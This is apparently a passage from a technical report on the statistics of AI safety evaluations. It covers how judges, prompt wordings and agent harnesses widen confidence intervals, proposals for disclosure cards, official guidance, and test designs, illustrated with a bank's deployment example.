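In the bank's example, the standard error from items and chance alone is 2.8 points with 100 items, while the full standard error is 5.7. A 95% interval based on the smaller figure would contain the average over all suitable judges and wordings only about 67% of the time. With 10,000 items, the full standard error falls slightly, to 5.0, but the smaller figure falls to 0.28, so an interval based on it understates the uncertainty far more and would contain that average only about 9% of the time.

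Messing found a milder version of this in simulations based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. When language models did the judging, intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons but only 78% coverage at 2,000.

The choice of harness can cause the same problem in comparisons of models. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using 22,198 runs of 17 models in six harnesses. The leaderboard's intervals, which include only the variation between repeated runs, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Once he added the interaction of model and harness, which has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. With an interaction of that size, a lead measured in one harness has a margin of error of about ±9.7 points (1.96 × √2 × 3.5),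 however many tasks the models attempt. Averaging over four harnesses would halve that margin.

These wider intervals are meant for conclusions about other judges, wordings or harnesses. A bank that will keep one harness and one system prompt can drop the terms for both from the formula, because including them would overstate the uncertainty in its own result.

### Proposals for reporting the results

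Gringras proposes a scorecard with a row for each configuration and a column for each safety benchmark. Each cell shows the change in score from a direct call to the model and is colored by the size of that change. A cell is green if the measured change is better than a 2-point loss, even if the data are too noisy to rule out a larger loss. The pooled scorecard can also hide effects that run in opposite directions for different models, such as those of map-reduce on sycophancy, so readers need the version that lists each model separately.

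He also recommends always reporting the number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the loss in safety. For map-reduce, it is about 14, or one extra unsafe response for about every 14 items, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 16.

The number is easy to explain to a manager, but it becomes unstable when the effect is small. ReAct's loss of 0.8 points gives 125, and its interval of 0.2 to 1.2 points gives a range of 83 to 500. If the interval for the loss includes zero, the number has no upper limit. It also doesn't reflect the starting rate. A rise in unsafe responses from 1% to 8.3% and one from 40% to 47.3% both give 14, though the first is an eightfold increase. The number applies only to requests like those in the test, and most of the bank's customers don't send such requests, so the bank can't predict failures by dividing its daily traffic by 14.

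Two other proposals focus on disclosing the configuration. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* asks for a Harness Card with seven groups of settings:

- **Execution:** the environment, network access and step limits
- **Tools:** the tool list and error messages
- **Context:** memory and how the harness shortens a long history
- **Scheduling:** retries, delegation and stopping rules
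- **Observability:** logs and traces
- **Verification:** checks on the output
- **Governance:** permissions, limits on side effects and points where a person must approve

The last group matters most for safety because it determines what a model can do after a bad decision. The card contains no results, so readers can see that two harnesses differ but not whether the difference matters. The paper therefore also recommends reporting scores for a grid of at least two models and two harnesses. The individual scores are more useful than the paper's ratio of harness variance to model variance.

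Li and colleagues' GRID card lists the exact settings, the score, the range of scores across a named set of configurations, how often a pass or fail verdict changes, how stable the ranking is, and everything the evaluator did not vary. The range can be informative. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54% on TruthfulQA across 48 configurations, but its scores ran from 14% to 69%.

Li and colleagues warn that a company can game the card by choosing which configurations to include, and they suggest that someone else should control a version for regulators. Publishing only the best of many attempts is a related problem. Messing cites a study that found that 27 private variants of Llama 4 were on Chatbot Arena before launch and that only the top scorer's result became public. If 27 equally good variants had scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would score about 6 points above average by luck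 alone. Evaluators should therefore always report how many configurations they tried and who chose them.

### Official guidance and developers' practice

According to NIST's statistical report, AI 800-3, evaluators should state whether they are reporting benchmark accuracy (on the test itself) or generalized accuracy (on similar questions). Keller and colleagues show that the usual formula for the interval, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models as one way to get more precise estimates, provided that evaluators disclose the assumptions.

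The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a guide that draws on work by the UK AI Security Institute. It recommends several trials per item, small runs before the full one, uncertainty intervals with every result, and complete logs. Evaluators should score all models the same way, but may adapt prompts to each model when measuring the most it can do. The guide recommends average scores for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. It does not rank these practices for evaluators with little money.

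However, the guide mainly covers capability tests. It excludes agents, attacks on safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, and most of the safety tests in the preceding sections fall into these categories. Gringras notes that neither NIST's AI 800-2 draft nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to repeat safety benchmarks in different harnesses or answer formats. A newer NIST draft, from August 2026, gives organizations a four-stage method for building their own tests instead of relying on a standard one, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

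Gringras reports that Anthropic, and later OpenAI and Google DeepMind, began using harnesses to test for dangerous capabilities, but that the ordinary safety benchmarks in model cards still use direct calls. Individual cards may differ. The confidence intervals in these documents can also be too narrow. OpenAI based the intervals in its 2025 GPT-5 system card on repeated attempts at the same problems and acknowledged, in a passage that Messing quotes, that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

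### Matching the report to the decision

To approve one deployment, the bank needs results for the exact model, system prompt, harness and permissions it will use. The report should give a rate for each serious kind of failure, with an upper limit on the true rate. For example, if no unverified address change occurs in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. Much of the budget should go to running new customer requests and to repeating many times the few requests that could do the most damage.

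If approval depends on a pass mark, the report should also show whether small changes to the configuration would alter the result. With a pass mark of 50% on TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B would pass in 24 of the 48 configurations in Li and colleagues' grid and fail in the rest. An approval should therefore list the configuration changes that would require a new test.

When choosing a model to buy, the bank needs to know the differences between candidates' scores more than the scores themselves. It should run every candidate on the same items in its current set-up and in a likely revision, then report each lead with its uncertainty interval in both. Judges, wordings and harnesses change a lead only if they affect the candidates differently. The pilot should estimate these interactions, and the bank should spend most of its budget on the largest. If a different candidate leads in each set-up, averaging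 the results would hide what the bank most needs to know.

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't know every configuration its customers will use, so it needs a table with a separate row for each common configuration and each of the worst plausible ones. An overall average is a poor basis for the decision because the generalizability coefficient for such a score is so uncertain. The developer can also release the model with conditions, such as requiring human approval for certain actions if the model is safe only with that protection.

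Gringras proposes three requirements for testing before release. Developers would report safety benchmarks in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, test models meant for agents in at least one harness that splits up tasks, and check what share of the safety instructions reaches the final model calls. The third requirement looks the most widely useful, because a harness could drop an instruction in almost any product. The case for the second is weaker, because much of the loss in his map-reduce tests came from missing answer options, which ordinary users never send.

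### When there are too many configurations to test

Eleven settings with two options each give 2,048 configurations, and no evaluator will test them all for every model. This is a good reason not to promise that a model is safe in general, but testing a few well-chosen configurations can still reveal a lot.

Screening designs are used to find the settings that matter. The statisticians Plackett and Burman devised one that estimates the main effects of 11 two-option settings from 12 configurations. Changing one setting at a time also takes 12 configurations, including the baseline, but each estimate uses only two of them. The screening design uses all 12 for every estimate, which makes each estimate's variance one sixth as large.

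Changing settings one at a time also misses their joint effects. Li and colleagues found that no single setting dominated on any of their benchmarks with written answers, so one-at-a-time tests would understate how far scores can move. Interactions between settings can also distort the 12-configuration design's estimates of main effects. That design is best for choosing two or three settings to cross fully with the models afterward.

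A search for the worst case uses each result to choose the next configuration. If removing an approval step raises the failure rate, the evaluator might keep it removed and add a system prompt that urges speed. This finds dangerous combinations faster than random sampling, but the lowest score in a search is partly due to bad luck. If 20 configurations all had a true safety rate of 90% and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the lowest score would average about 86%. The evaluator should therefore rerun the worst configuration on new items before reporting its score. The search may also have missed a worse configuration, so its result doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety.

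Products also change after the test, so the bank can keep a fixed set of requests and rerun it after every change to the model, system prompt, tools or harness. Suppose 10% of the requests normally get a safe response on one run and an unsafe response on the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop in safety, the bank needs about 310 requests, each run before and after the change. Detecting a 2-point drop takes about 1,950. A small set is therefore enough to catch a serious fault after a routine update, but a new model justifies repeating the full test.

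Even frequent retests use requests that someone thought of in advance. In a March 2026 report on monitoring deployed systems, NIST describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in real use as well as test them beforehand. The bank could check a random sample of completed address changes against its verification records, which would also reveal failures in configurations nobody had tested.
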